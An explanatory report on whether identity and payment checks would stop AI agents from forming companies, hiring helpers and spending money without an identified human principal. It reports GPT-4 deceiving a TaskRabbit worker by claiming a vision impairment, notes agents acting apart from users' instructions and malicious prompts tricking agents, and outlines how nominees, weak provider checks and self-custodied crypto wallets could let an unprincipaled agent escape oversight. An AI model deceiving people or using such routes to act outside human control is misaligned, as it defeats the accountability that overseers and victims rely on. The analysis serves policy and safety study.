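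The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email to providers to test how its content affected their replies. In the control version, the consultant came from a rich country with little perceived corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he worked on government procurement in a country widely seen as corrupt. In the terrorism version, he worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities and came from a country that many associate with terrorist financing. Other versions mentioned legal penalties for not checking identity or offered extra money for confidentiality.

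A provider complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID. In 48 per cent of the replies, the provider did not ask for proper identification, including 22 per cent in which it did not ask for any. The table uses the researchers' counts for their international sample, which left out most of the American providers. The last four columns are shares of the replies.

| Email | Replied | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID | Refused |
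|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 55% | 34% | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| Corruption risk | 46% | 33% | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| Terrorism risk | 42% | 37% | 26% | 13% | 24% |
| Penalties mentioned | 50% | 32% | 38% | 15% | 15% |
| Extra money offered | 50% | 28% | 35% | 12% | 25% |

The risky consultants received fewer replies, but the providers that did reply treated them much like anyone else. About a third asked for certified documents, whether the consultant was a low-risk Dane or a plausible front for a corrupt official. Reminding providers of the penalties did not make them stricter. Findley and colleagues emphasise that offering extra money made providers less likely to ask for certified documents. But it did not make them more likely to ask for nothing, so it seems mostly to have led to weaker checks and more refusals.

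Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries. In the separate American sample, only 10 of 1,722 providers met the full standard, and 41.5 per cent of those that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample. Delaware was among the states whose providers were most likely to ask for no documents.

The consultants in the experiment were fictitious and communicated only by email, so it is the closest thing to a measurement of what an AI agent without a principal would face when buying a company. On average, a buyer had to approach about 12 providers to get an offer that required no identification, which wouldn't deter an agent the way it might a person. However, the researchers counted offers rather than finished companies, and a company bought this way would still need a tax number and a bank account.

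An American provider who refused the terrorism version said that, to be useful, a Florida company would need somebody local to "put their name on it" and open its bank accounts. The provider would not consider doing that for less than $5,000 a month, and evidently saw answering for a stranger as a much bigger favour than filing the papers.

The study also found that corporate service providers in several countries that regulate them almost always asked for identity documents, so the weak results elsewhere do not mean that such checks are bound to fail.

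### Later experiments on providers and banks

The group repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their ownership rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports no improvement. Offers that required no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of all approaches, while full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. Refusals also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent. The researchers call their conclusions tentative because they searched for providers differently the second time and the industry had changed.

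They also compared the first experiment with a database of financial secrecy laws in 61 jurisdictions. Providers tended to comply more where the laws were stricter, but the laws accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in compliance (r² = 0.17). Among the major jurisdictions, the United States had by far the widest gap between its laws and its providers' behaviour.

For the next experiment, the original three researchers formed real companies and asked banks for accounts. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes 12 companies, registered in places including New Zealand, the Seychelles and Pakistan. The researchers approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms on the companies' behalf, and varied the companies' stated revenue from $500,000 to $30 million.

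Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that neither risk nor money made much difference to how banks responded. Banks were more likely to ignore or refuse companies that appeared linked to terrorist financing, but otherwise they "only marginally differentiated", if at all, between risky and safe customers. The paper suggests that banks may follow fixed routines instead of weighing up each customer as the rules require.

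A bank that follows a routine will ask an AI agent's company for the same documents as any other company, which is an obstacle if they must be the owner's. But ICIJ reports that about a third of the replies that asked for identification did not specify whose it had to be, so any representative's would apparently have been enough. A nominee can easily satisfy such a request without lying, although these were first replies to an enquiry and a bank might have asked for more before opening an account.

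### When AI agents hire people

In an early test of an AI system hiring a human helper, in 2023, the Alignment Research Center had GPT-4 ask a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. The non-profit was assessing whether the model could act on its own, before OpenAI released it. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Unlike today's agents, which can operate websites themselves, GPT-4 had a researcher operate the website for it, so the episode was mainly evidence that the model could produce a convincing lie.

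AI agents can also hire people through RentAHuman, a marketplace designed for them that opened in February 2026. Agents post paid tasks there through a software connection. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that the site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups. The commentary also notes that an agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer, which would make it a delegated agent.

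*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers 303 RentAHuman listings collected on 20 February, 99 of which came through software channels that people can also use. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 task listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. The site labelled 676 of the posters as human and 71 as agents or bots. Those labels are not very reliable, because in February the site had labelled every listing from a software channel as human.

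Applicants far outnumbered jobs. The 303 listings in February had attracted almost 51,000 applications, with a median of 29 each. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no place filled, so posters could apparently close a task without hiring anyone. By the end of May, 404 of the 779 listings had been cancelled. Two rival sites had one listing in total. The studies covered only advertisements, so they cannot show how often an agent has successfully hired someone.

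Mehta and Deshkumar classed four of the 303 listings as asking the worker to stand in for someone else. These listings paid a median of $60 an hour, the highest rate of any type of abuse they found. They attribute them to people using the website, not to AI agents. They also tested seven simple screening rules on the same data, which caught 52 suspicious listings with one false alarm. The site had no such screening at the time.

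In YeckehZaare's sample of tasks on the site, 30.9 per cent required workers to prove who they were, and 24.4 per cent required them to use or verify an outside account. But the workers had no dependable way to find out whether their employer was a person.

### The North Korean remote workers

North Korea's IT workers are the best evidence of how much hired helpers can do for a party that cannot identify itself. Sanctions prevent these workers from openly taking jobs at American companies. According to the US Justice Department, thousands have worked remotely under other people's identities, some stolen and some lent. Helpers in the United States received the employers' computers and handled some of the pay. In July 2025, a federal court sentenced one helper, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme involved more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17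 million.

The employers had checked identities that were real but belonged to someone else. The workers then kept their jobs by doing the work, and an AI agent could do the same if it did competent office work. One helper could serve many workers, so a large operation did not need many accomplices.

But the comparison is limited because the North Korean workers were people who could answer an interviewer's questions and draw on a government's money and experience. An agent without a principal would have to find and pay its own helpers, possibly without a bank account. The case is therefore stronger evidence about the checks than about what AI agents can do.

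### What investigators can do with a stand-in

A nominee hides who is in control. When a straw owner presents a valid passport, the bank's records point investigators towards the wrong person, and the same tactic can mislead the British check on directors. A nominee is also more useful to an agent than a forged document, because a real person can take a phone call or visit a branch.

On the other hand, the police can find the nominee. In the North Korean cases, American courts could reach the Arizona helper but not most of the workers. Hiring a human brings a penalty back into Surden's formula for deterrence, although it falls on the human, not the agent. If the threat of prison deters enough potential helpers, the agent will have trouble finding one.

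A human can also have second thoughts. The TaskRabbit worker's question to GPT-4 was a small example, and a truthful answer might have ended the test. Each additional helper is also a potential witness. If each helper independently had a 5 per cent chance of going to the police, an agent that used 20 helpers would face a 64 per cent chance that at least one did (1 − 0.95²⁰).

That calculation assumes that each helper sees enough to become suspicious. Marketplaces make this less likely by dividing a project into small tasks, and Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see a task's description but not its purpose. Someone who photographs a building or collects a parcel may have nothing to report. A nominee director or an account holder deals with the client for longer and receives official letters, so they are more likely to notice that something is wrong.

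How much a stand-in weakens a check depends on the check's purpose. A stand-in seriously weakens a check meant to establish who controls a company. But a check meant to prevent an agent from acting without involving at least one traceable human may still work, especially if that human has to do something in person.

### A nominee who does not know the client is software

A nominee director who deals with a client only by email may believe the client is a businessman abroad when it is actually an AI agent without a principal. This mistake will often make little difference to the nominee's liability, which depends more on what the nominee said and knew about the transaction than on whether the client was human.

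People who lend their identity are most clearly liable when they make false statements. Anyone who signs an American application for a tax number declares under penalty of perjury that, to the best of their knowledge, it is true. A person who names themselves as the responsible party knows whether they control the company's money. If they don't control it, the statement is false whoever the client is, and believing that the client was human is no defence. The same applies to a straw owner who certifies to a bank that they run the company.

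Money laundering is harder to prove against someone who was deceived. The main US offence requires the person to know that the money came from some kind of crime. American courts can treat a mule who suspected a crime and deliberately avoided finding out as having known. But a mule who sincerely believed the work was an ordinary payments job may not be guilty, and an AI agent that wrote convincing emails could make that belief more reasonable.

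Directors have duties even if nobody has committed a crime. In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires them to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care. A nominee director who approved whatever arrived by email could hardly plead ignorance of who sent it or why, since failing to ask may itself be a breach of duty.

A helper who signs a contract as director of an existing company normally binds only the company. If the helper instead signs on behalf of the supposed businessman, there is no legal person to bind. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law, a representative becomes a party to the contract if they knew or had reason to know that the principal did not exist or lacked the capacity to contract. A representative who had no reason to know may still owe damages, because they implicitly promised that they had authority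 to bind someone.

Workers hired for small errands face the least legal risk. Someone who posts a letter for an unseen employer usually makes no statement to an official and has no duty to investigate. Unless legislators make helpers liable regardless of what they knew, such a worker will have little legal reason to ask who the employer is. A nominee has more reason to ask, but a nominee with no savings cannot compensate a victim, even if a court finds them liable.

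## Payment services built for AI agents

Since 2025, card networks, technology companies and payment firms have built services that let software spend money for a customer whom a bank or wallet provider has already identified. A principal can therefore have an agent pay for things without using a nominee or a hired helper. The principal still has to pass an identity check, but may no longer have to take part in each purchase.

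### How a delegated agent pays

Most of these services follow a similar sequence. Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce* describes the version that Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, offers to digital wallets:

1. **Identification.** The wallet provider establishes who the customer is, usually long before the customer uses an agent.
2. **Linking.** The customer connects the agent to the wallet once and confirms this with a passkey, a login credential kept on their own device.
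3. **Limits.** The customer decides how much the agent may spend and where.
4. **Spending.** The agent pays with a one-time credential, and the system checks each payment against the limits.

After the third step the customer has nothing more to do, because the wallet processes later payments automatically.

The one-time credential is a form of tokenization. Evident's *How to unchain your agent* describes tokenization as replacing the customer's card with a digital stand-in, so that the agent can check out without handling the card. A token that works only for one agent, shop or amount is also less useful to a thief than a card number.

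### The main designs

Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in spring 2025, adapt the existing card system. The agent receives a token linked to the customer's card and uses it to pay the shop through the usual network. FX News Group's *Ant International’s Antom launches agentic payment solution* names Antom, Ant's merchant service, among the first Asia Pacific partners to work with both. Their pilots combine tokens with authentication and controls on transactions.

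Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025, mainly serves to prove what the customer authorised. Ant International, a launch partner, calls it "an open rulebook" for transactions that agents make with users' authorisation. Customers who are present sign a digital mandate for the final basket. If they expect to be away, they sign a mandate in advance with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent may buy once those conditions are met. The protocol can work with cards, bank transfers or crypto. In *SoK*, a survey of agent payment security, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 as of early 2026.

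OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, released their Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month as AP2. It lets a shopper buy from a shop without leaving ChatGPT. In the original version, the shopper confirms the order, and Stripe issues a token that only that shop can use, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The shop remains the seller and handles delivery and returns.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes Ant's Account for Agent, introduced in September 2026, as a business account that an agent can hold. Ant checks the agent's identity and monitors its activity in real time, and the business can intervene. Since the product is for businesses, the legal customer is presumably the business, whatever name appears on the account.

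| Design | What the agent gets | When a human approves |
|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard | A token linked to the customer's card | When linking the agent, and later if the customer's settings require it |
| AP2 | A signed mandate | On the final basket, or in advance |
| OpenAI and Stripe, as launched | A token for one shop and a set amount | On each order |
| Account for Agent | A business account with set permissions | When setting the permissions |

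### Following a $40 purchase

Suppose a woman has linked an AI agent to her credit card through a card network's service. She asks the agent to replace her desk lamp for no more than $50, and it finds one for $40.

| Hop | Who has checked whom | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Her card account | Her bank identified her when she applied | Which software she would later use |
| The agent | The network approved the agent, and she confirmed the link | Whether the agent will understand her |
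| The shop | The shop, or its software, checks that the token is valid | Who she is, beyond a name and delivery address |
| The shop's payment processor | The processor identified the business behind the shop | Whether the lamp is any good |
| Approval of the payment | The network matches the token to her card, and her bank approves $40 | Whether she wanted this lamp |

The buyer's bank and the shop's payment processor both did their identity checks before she needed a lamp. During the purchase itself, computers check credentials and limits.

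Who bears a loss depends on what went wrong. If the lamp never arrives, she can dispute the charge with her bank, and the shop or its processor will usually bear the cost. If a thief uses the token, federal law protects her from most or all of the loss. But if the agent picks a lamp she dislikes, she will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy, because she authorised the purchase.

It is less clear who pays if a malicious web page tricks the agent. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Zor Gorelov of the advisory firm Klaros Group warns that banks may not be liable for losses that a customer's authorised agent causes. The relevant rules are Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, and Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers. Regulation E generally does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access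 to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop allowing that person's transfers. Software is not a person, so a consumer might argue that this exception doesn't apply to an agent. Gorelov adds that liability could shift to the company that provides the agent if the agent acts improperly.

A signed mandate would settle some of these disputes. If the buyer had set a limit of $50, the mandate could show that the agent had no authority to buy a $400 lamp. It would help less if the agent bought a $40 lamp in the wrong colour and the buyer had never mentioned colour.

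For now, providers' contracts fill some of the gap, but they differ on who bears the losses. Robinhood, an American stockbroker, launched accounts for trading agents in May 2026. The accounts hold the agent's money separately, let customers set hard spending limits and include a button to shut the agent off. But Robinhood's terms make the user responsible for "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Ant, by contrast, promises to cover 100 per cent of business customers' losses when a malicious prompt tricks an agent or the agent misreads an instruction, PYMNTS reports. Ant says no other payments firm offers this.

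Ant's guarantee gives it a financial reason to be careful about which agents it lets spend money. A company press release carried by Treasury Today describes an "Agent Trust Rating" that determines whether an agent is trustworthy and how much autonomy it gets. The guarantee's value will depend on how Ant distinguishes a misread instruction from a badly written one.

SAS, a software company that sells fraud detection to banks, predicts a surge in disputes of this kind, according to the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money*. SAS gives the example of an agent that buys a $900 toaster nobody approved. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, told an American Banker conference that new regulation would come through "a new set of accidents".

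### Whose identity Meow checks

Meow, the San Francisco company whose LLC service works through Claude, has gone furthest towards letting agents open accounts. It is not a bank, and Grasshopper Bank provides the accounts. The launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), includes "complete KYC" in its list of what an agent can do from start to finish. In May, Meow's chief executive announced that agents could also form the company. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes a future in which each agent runs its own LLC, with its own account and card. The Miami Herald wrote that banks' insistence on a human signature had kept agents away from money, and that "that lock just came off".

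Meow's own documentation does not support that conclusion. Meow's *How AI Agents Compliantly Operate Business Accounts Within KYC and AML Rules* explains that the company checks the business and its human owners, "not the AI software itself" in effect, and that those humans remain fully responsible for the account. A July post, Crawford (2026), in *Founder Identity Verification*, calls the identity step "the single human-touch moment" in the process. It works as follows:

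1. The agent asks for a verification link from Plaid, a company that connects financial apps to banks, and passes the link to the founder.
2. On a phone or webcam, the founder photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. They also give a tax number and home address.
3. Plaid compares the selfie with the document, and checks the number and address against outside records.
4. The bank runs its own customer identification checks on the results.
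5. The agent learns only whether the founder passed, along with a reference and the time.

The agent can therefore complete the check only by getting a human to do it. Crawford gives two reasons for this design. One is security, since a language model is a poor place to keep a Social Security number. The other is that the bank has to verify its customer in a system that it controls or has contracted for. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), written by an investor in Meow, reports the same experience from the customer's side. The agent worked through the application alone until it reached the verification documents, which a human had to approve. The investor also notes that the agent is not the legal account holder.

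Foreign founders may face a lighter check. Those without a US taxpayer number can use a passport and proof of address, and the bank decides case by case whether that is enough.

Meow's *Understanding Beneficial Ownership* sets out which humans have to verify their identities. Meow uses the federal 25 per cent ownership threshold for American companies but lowers it to 10 per cent for foreign ones. If a subsidiary applies, the parent company's owners must verify their identities. If nobody meets the threshold, the person who controls the company must verify theirs.

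The same person can be behind many companies, however. Crawford says that Meow reuses a founder's verification for later companies, without asking for another document or selfie. A Meow page refers to operators who have passed KYC checks "for each distinct corporate entity". Both statements could be true if the bank reviews every new company but relies on stored proof of the owner's identity. A founder could then verify their identity once for a dozen companies, each with an agent, an account and a card. The IRS's rule on responsible parties would not prevent this.

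Meow's promise that agents cannot move money alone is a default setting. The customer can switch wires, bank transfers and card payments on or off, and set limits per day and per payment. Meow's *How to Assign Granular Financial Permissions to Automated AI Agents* describes three levels:

- **Read-only:** the agent can see the account.
- **Request-to-spend:** the agent prepares a payment and a human approves it.
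- **Full autonomy:** the agent pays without asking, if the customer has opted in.

Meow's *How the Request-to-Spend Model Works* recommends that most businesses start with approvals and drop them once the agent's proposed payments are predictable and have needed little correction over several reviews. Meow evidently expects many satisfied customers to stop approving individual payments. Spending limits stay in place at every level of autonomy. What Meow calls "full autonomy" seems closest to delegated, the third level on the four-level scale that Mao and colleagues use, in which an agent acts within set limits and humans review its work periodically.

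### Know Your Agent

Firms that accept payments from agents need to know more than who the customer is. Know Your Agent (KYA) is a name for proposed checks on which agent is acting, for whom, and with what authority. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, divides it into five:

1. **Identity.** Which agent is this, who operates it, and which legal person ultimately stands behind it?
2. **Capability.** What can the agent do, and which model and tools does it use?
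3. **Authority.** Which accounts may it use, and up to what limits?
4. **Provenance.** What evidence connects this action to an instruction?
5. **Recourse.** Who can pause the agent, withdraw its authority or put right what it did?

Gong stresses that capability is different from authority, since an agent may be able to send wires without having permission to send a particular one. The checks also have to continue after approval, because a developer can change an agent's model or tools while its permissions stay the same.

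Identifying the customer is only part of the identity check. The most significant addition is the provenance check, which tests whether anyone intended a particular payment. Banks' identification rules barely address this. Checking who operates the agent also covers the developer, though knowing the developer's name would not reveal a secret deal with a retailer.

KYA still depends on the older checks, because someone must already have identified the legal person behind the agent. An agent without a principal could not truthfully pass the identity check or name anyone from whom others could seek recourse.

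Definitions of KYA vary. Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant told the American Banker conference that a bank should confirm that it has the right human and the right agent, that the agent has permission to act, and that the customer meant the agent to do what it did. Gorelov wants agents to be authenticated, authorised, auditable and "aligned", meaning that they comply with regulatory, ethical and fiduciary standards. A bank can check a spending limit much more easily than alignment in this sense. In September 2026, Ant, Visa and Mastercard began developing a shared framework, according to TechNode's *Ant International, Visa and Mastercard develop Know-Your-Agent framework for AI payments* (2026). Without one, a shop might not recognise an agent that a bank had approved.

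### Agents inside customers' bank accounts

These checks work only for agents that identify themselves, but many people have found it easier to give an agent their password. In October 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios that major American banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had willingly shared the login, which most banks' terms forbid. In other cases, agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

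One bank executive told Mills that it was hard to tell one agent from another, or an agent with the customer's permission from one that had gained access without it. Ward had the same worry about Truist, his own bank. He told the American Banker conference that he had recently built working agents in about ten minutes, and doubted that the bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his own.

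Monitoring after login is harder too. Gorelov gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to check her balance every day and move anything above $2,000 into savings. Fraud systems flag behaviour that is unusual for a human, so they could flag frequent automatic transfers even when the transfers are harmless. Banks may see more of these false alarms as more customers use agents.

Banks have responded first by restricting access. According to Mills, Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Banks are also rewriting their terms of service, and some are planning how to restore customers' access after a serious incident. Most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it, much as they already let budgeting apps view an account but not move money.

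The report relies largely on unnamed sources and gives no count of agents or losses. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". That does not rule out agents that customers had let in, and CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* quotes Mills as saying that many of the cases involve such agents. The evidence is therefore stronger for customers breaking their banks' rules than for agents escaping their customers' control.

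Blocking agents is unlikely to be a lasting solution. Several executives told Mills that customers would want to use agents and that banks needed a middle ground. Services that give agents separate credentials offer one, because the bank can see when an agent is acting and cancel its access without locking out the customer. If the customer shares a password with the agent instead, the bank may be unable to do either.

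### One approval for thousands of payments

Payment services for agents still link payments to an identified person and can improve the record of what happened, but they often remove the moment when that person considers a particular payment. The evidentiary function that Fuller attributed to formalities survives and may improve, while the cautionary function shifts to when the customer sets the limits.

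One decision on that day can cover a very large number of actions. Ant's system lets agents pay each other as little as $0.000001, so an allowance of $40 would cover 40 million payments of that size. Even at ordinary prices, a spending cap only loosely limits what an agent does. Each of Mona's ten orders to the Stockholm café's supplier might well have passed a cap, but a human asked to approve the third would probably have noticed a problem.

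Gong proposes matching controls to risk rather than requiring a human to approve everything. An agent could make a small payment to an approved supplier by itself. A new supplier, an unusual amount or a change in the agent's permissions would require human review, and a serious anomaly would suspend the agent's authority. Gong would place the strictest limits close to the wallet or account, so that they hold even if the agent misbehaves. A human would also review decisions when the agent is unsure, and sometimes when it is suspiciously confident in an ambiguous situation, since an attacker may have manipulated it.

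These controls are arguably better than friction. A person who has to approve hundreds of payments a day will probably stop reading them, but a limit applies equally to every payment. A log can show what went wrong, and a principal can revoke one agent's credential in seconds. Surden's account of latent constraints suggests that friction burdens honest users too. Meow's chief executive similarly argues in *Spend Controls for AI Agents* (Arvanaghi, 2026) that an agent should start with no ability to move money and gain each power separately, with a cap and a category of permitted spending. Meow sells such controls, but the argument does not depend on that.

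The argument is strongest where the main danger is that the principal will lose money. Spending limits protect other people less, because an agent can cause harm while spending little, and a principal with bad intentions can set the limits as high as the provider allows.

Limits, logs and revocation also depend on someone paying attention. If the owner of a business dies or forgets about an agent, nobody reads the log or revokes the agent's access. Under Meow's request-to-spend setting, the agent's next payment would wait indefinitely for approval. With full autonomy, the agent could keep paying within its limits until the money ran out or someone at the bank intervened. A permission that expired unless a human renewed it would stop such an agent without anyone having to approve each purchase. Gong includes time limits among the controls that an agent's wallet should support.

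## Crypto wallets and stablecoins

Banks and card networks let an agent spend money only on behalf of a customer they have identified. Crypto networks have no such requirement. Anyone, including a program, can create a self-custodied wallet, which only the holder of its secret key controls. The wallet can receive and spend stablecoins without any bank knowing that it exists. Identity checks apply mostly when someone converts between crypto and ordinary money.

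### Why a wallet needs no identity

A bank account exists because a bank opened it for someone, whereas a crypto address follows from a number. On Ethereum and related blockchains, software creates an address in three steps:

1. It picks a secret key, *k*, at random from almost 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers.
2. It multiplies a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve by that number to get the public key, *K* = *k* × *G*. This takes a moment, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from *K* to *k*.
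3. It runs *K* through a hash function, which turns data into a string of fixed length, and keeps the last 20 bytes as the address.

No one issues the keys, and there are so many possible keys that two people are extremely unlikely to pick the same one. The wallet spends money by signing a transfer with *k*. The computers that run the network check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough to pay. They accept a valid signature whether it comes from a person, a company or a program. This is the main reason Xu wants agents to use blockchains, where taking part requires "no government approval or institutional sponsorship". It also helps explain why the models that AISI tested in 2025 could handle crypto transactions but not an identity check.

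A valid signature shows only that whoever made the transfer knew the key, not that a person was involved, that anyone intended the payment or that anyone will take responsibility for it.

Keys are also easy to copy, and anyone with a copy can spend the money. An agent therefore has sole control of its wallet only if nobody else knows the key, and a developer who set up the wallet will often have kept it. Xu proposes running agents on secure hardware that could prove nobody has seen their keys. If an agent had no principal, this would leave nobody able to take the money back.

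### An x402 payment, step by step

The most widely used way for agents to pay in crypto is x402, a protocol that Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, introduced in May 2025. It is named after the status code 402, "Payment Required". According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, engineers reserved the code in 1997 for a time when paying for web content would be routine. Card fees made very small payments uneconomic, and the web came to rely on advertising instead.

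Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. The sequence below condenses the nine steps in Coinbase's *How it works*:

1. The agent asks a web server for the forecast.
2. The server replies that payment is required, and gives the price, the address to pay and the kinds of payment it accepts.
3. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a service that checks and submits payments, whether the payment is valid.
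5. If it is, the server prepares the forecast and asks the facilitator to carry out the transfer on the blockchain.
6. The facilitator confirms the transfer, and the server delivers the forecast.

Nobody asks for a name. The buyer supplies an address and a signature, and the seller supplies another address. The facilitator could compare the buyer's address with a list of sanctioned ones, but that would not identify the buyer.

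The buyer also needs no account with the seller. Cloudflare's *x402* describes clients paying "without accounts, sessions, or API keys". Data sellers traditionally asked for an account and a card, and the card was linked to a bank that had identified its holder. A seller that accepts x402 no longer relies on the bank's identity check.

An x402 payment looks on the blockchain like any other authorised transfer of USDC, the dollar stablecoin issued by Circle, because the exchange between client and server happens off the blockchain, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). An outsider cannot see what the buyer received, or whether the buyer was an AI agent or a simple script. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) adds that no human reviews the payment between the agent's signature and the transfer.

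### How much agents pay

Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports figures from Chainalysis, another analytics firm, that show how quickly x402 payments have grown. By mid-2025, agents and scripts had made only about 1,500 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase helped to create. A little over a year later, the total had passed 138 million. More than 87 per cent of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

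These totals greatly overstate how much agents buy. The facilitator pays the network's fee, so someone who controls both the paying and the receiving wallet can make millions of payments at almost no cost. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 280 days of payments on Base up to 23 June 2026, and traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went. They sorted the payments into three groups:

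- **Fictitious, 21.2 per cent.** A wallet paid itself, or the money circulated within a group of wallets and never left it.
- **Internal, 63.8 per cent.** The payer and the recipient belonged to a group of wallets linked mainly by shared funding. Some of these groups could be platforms that manage wallets for real customers.
- **Unattributed, 15.0 per cent.** The money went to someone outside any group that the researchers could identify.

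In one internal group, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98 per cent of its income back to the funder. In another case, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. The fees for all 136.7 million payments totalled only about $356,000.

Some of the early x402 traffic came from people buying a speculative memecoin called PING. crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* says that users had to pay through x402 to create units of PING, and that activity cooled when interest in it faded.

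Other analyses use different periods, blockchains and lists of facilitators. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found far fewer payments on Base, perhaps partly because it tracked 21 facilitators where Ling and colleagues tracked 30. Visa commissioned its figures from the data firm Artemis, which removed the artificial and test traffic it could identify. The last column is the total value divided by the number of payments.

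| Analysis | What it covers | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Visa | x402 to 21 April 2026, after removing artificial traffic | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| *The Web4 Agent Economy* | Base | 11.6 million | $639,049 | 5 cents |

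Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, which is inconsistent with its own totals. A few large transfers also raise the averages above most individual payments.

Ling and colleagues conclude that independent trade on Base was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the money that demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The upper figure includes all trade they could not prove fictitious. The range is too wide to support much of a conclusion about growth, but even the upper figure is less than half the headline value.

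Hodge tried to estimate how much of the trade came from AI agents. He removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Under a permissive test, he counted as an agent any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. A strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to appear in a public register of agents or to have paid more than one seller. Agents accounted for 0.6 per cent of the remaining value under the strict test and 7.5 per cent under the permissive one, or roughly $154,000 and $1.9 million.

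Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss agents that repeatedly buy one service at one price, because such agents look like scripts. He estimates that agents spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Meta reports that purchases by its agent Muse average more than $200, so $11,000 would cover about 55 of them. Delegated agents therefore probably spend much more on ordinary shopping, mostly with cards, than agents spend on these blockchains.

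### Exchanges and the limits of their checks

Most people get crypto through an on-ramp, a service that turns ordinary money into crypto, and use an off-ramp to turn it back. Exchanges usually offer both. In the United States, many of these firms are money transmitters, which have lighter duties than banks. According to FinCEN, they do not need a formal customer identification programme, but they must have procedures for verifying customers and collect identifying information for transfers above $3,000. Large exchanges generally still identify customers at sign-up.

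Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN recently withdrew a six-year-old proposal to greatly lower the threshold for collecting identity data on cross-border transfers and to apply the requirement to crypto. The change would have made little difference to payments of a few cents. Hodge observes that agents' payments are too small for almost all value-based controls and too numerous for almost all count-based ones.

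The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) requires exchanges to pass on the sender's and recipient's names with larger transfers. This rule applies to firms, so it does not cover transfers between two self-custodied wallets. In a March 2026 report on stablecoins and self-custodied wallets, which it calls "unhosted", the FATF identified direct transfers between these wallets as a serious weakness because no regulated firm takes part. It named issuers' power to freeze tokens as one possible response.

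The European Union will ban anonymous crypto accounts from 10 July 2027, under the same regulation that changes its banks' identity checks. The ban covers accounts that exchanges and other firms keep for customers, including those that let customers conceal their transactions. It does not cover companies that supply wallet software but have no control over the money. An agent without a principal will still be able to create a wallet in the EU, but it will not be able to honestly open an account at an exchange there.

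If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-custodied wallet that they say is theirs, a European exchange must also check that the customer controls it. A delegated agent's principal can pass this check, but if an agent has no principal, the exchange would have no customer to ask.

### Stablecoin issuers and the power to freeze

Unlike bitcoin, a stablecoin has an issuer, which takes in dollars, creates tokens and promises to buy them back at face value. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, regulates these issuers in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published its main rule under the act in October 2026. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the rule covers reserves, redemption, custody and risk management, and takes effect with the act on 18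 January 2027. It leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking.

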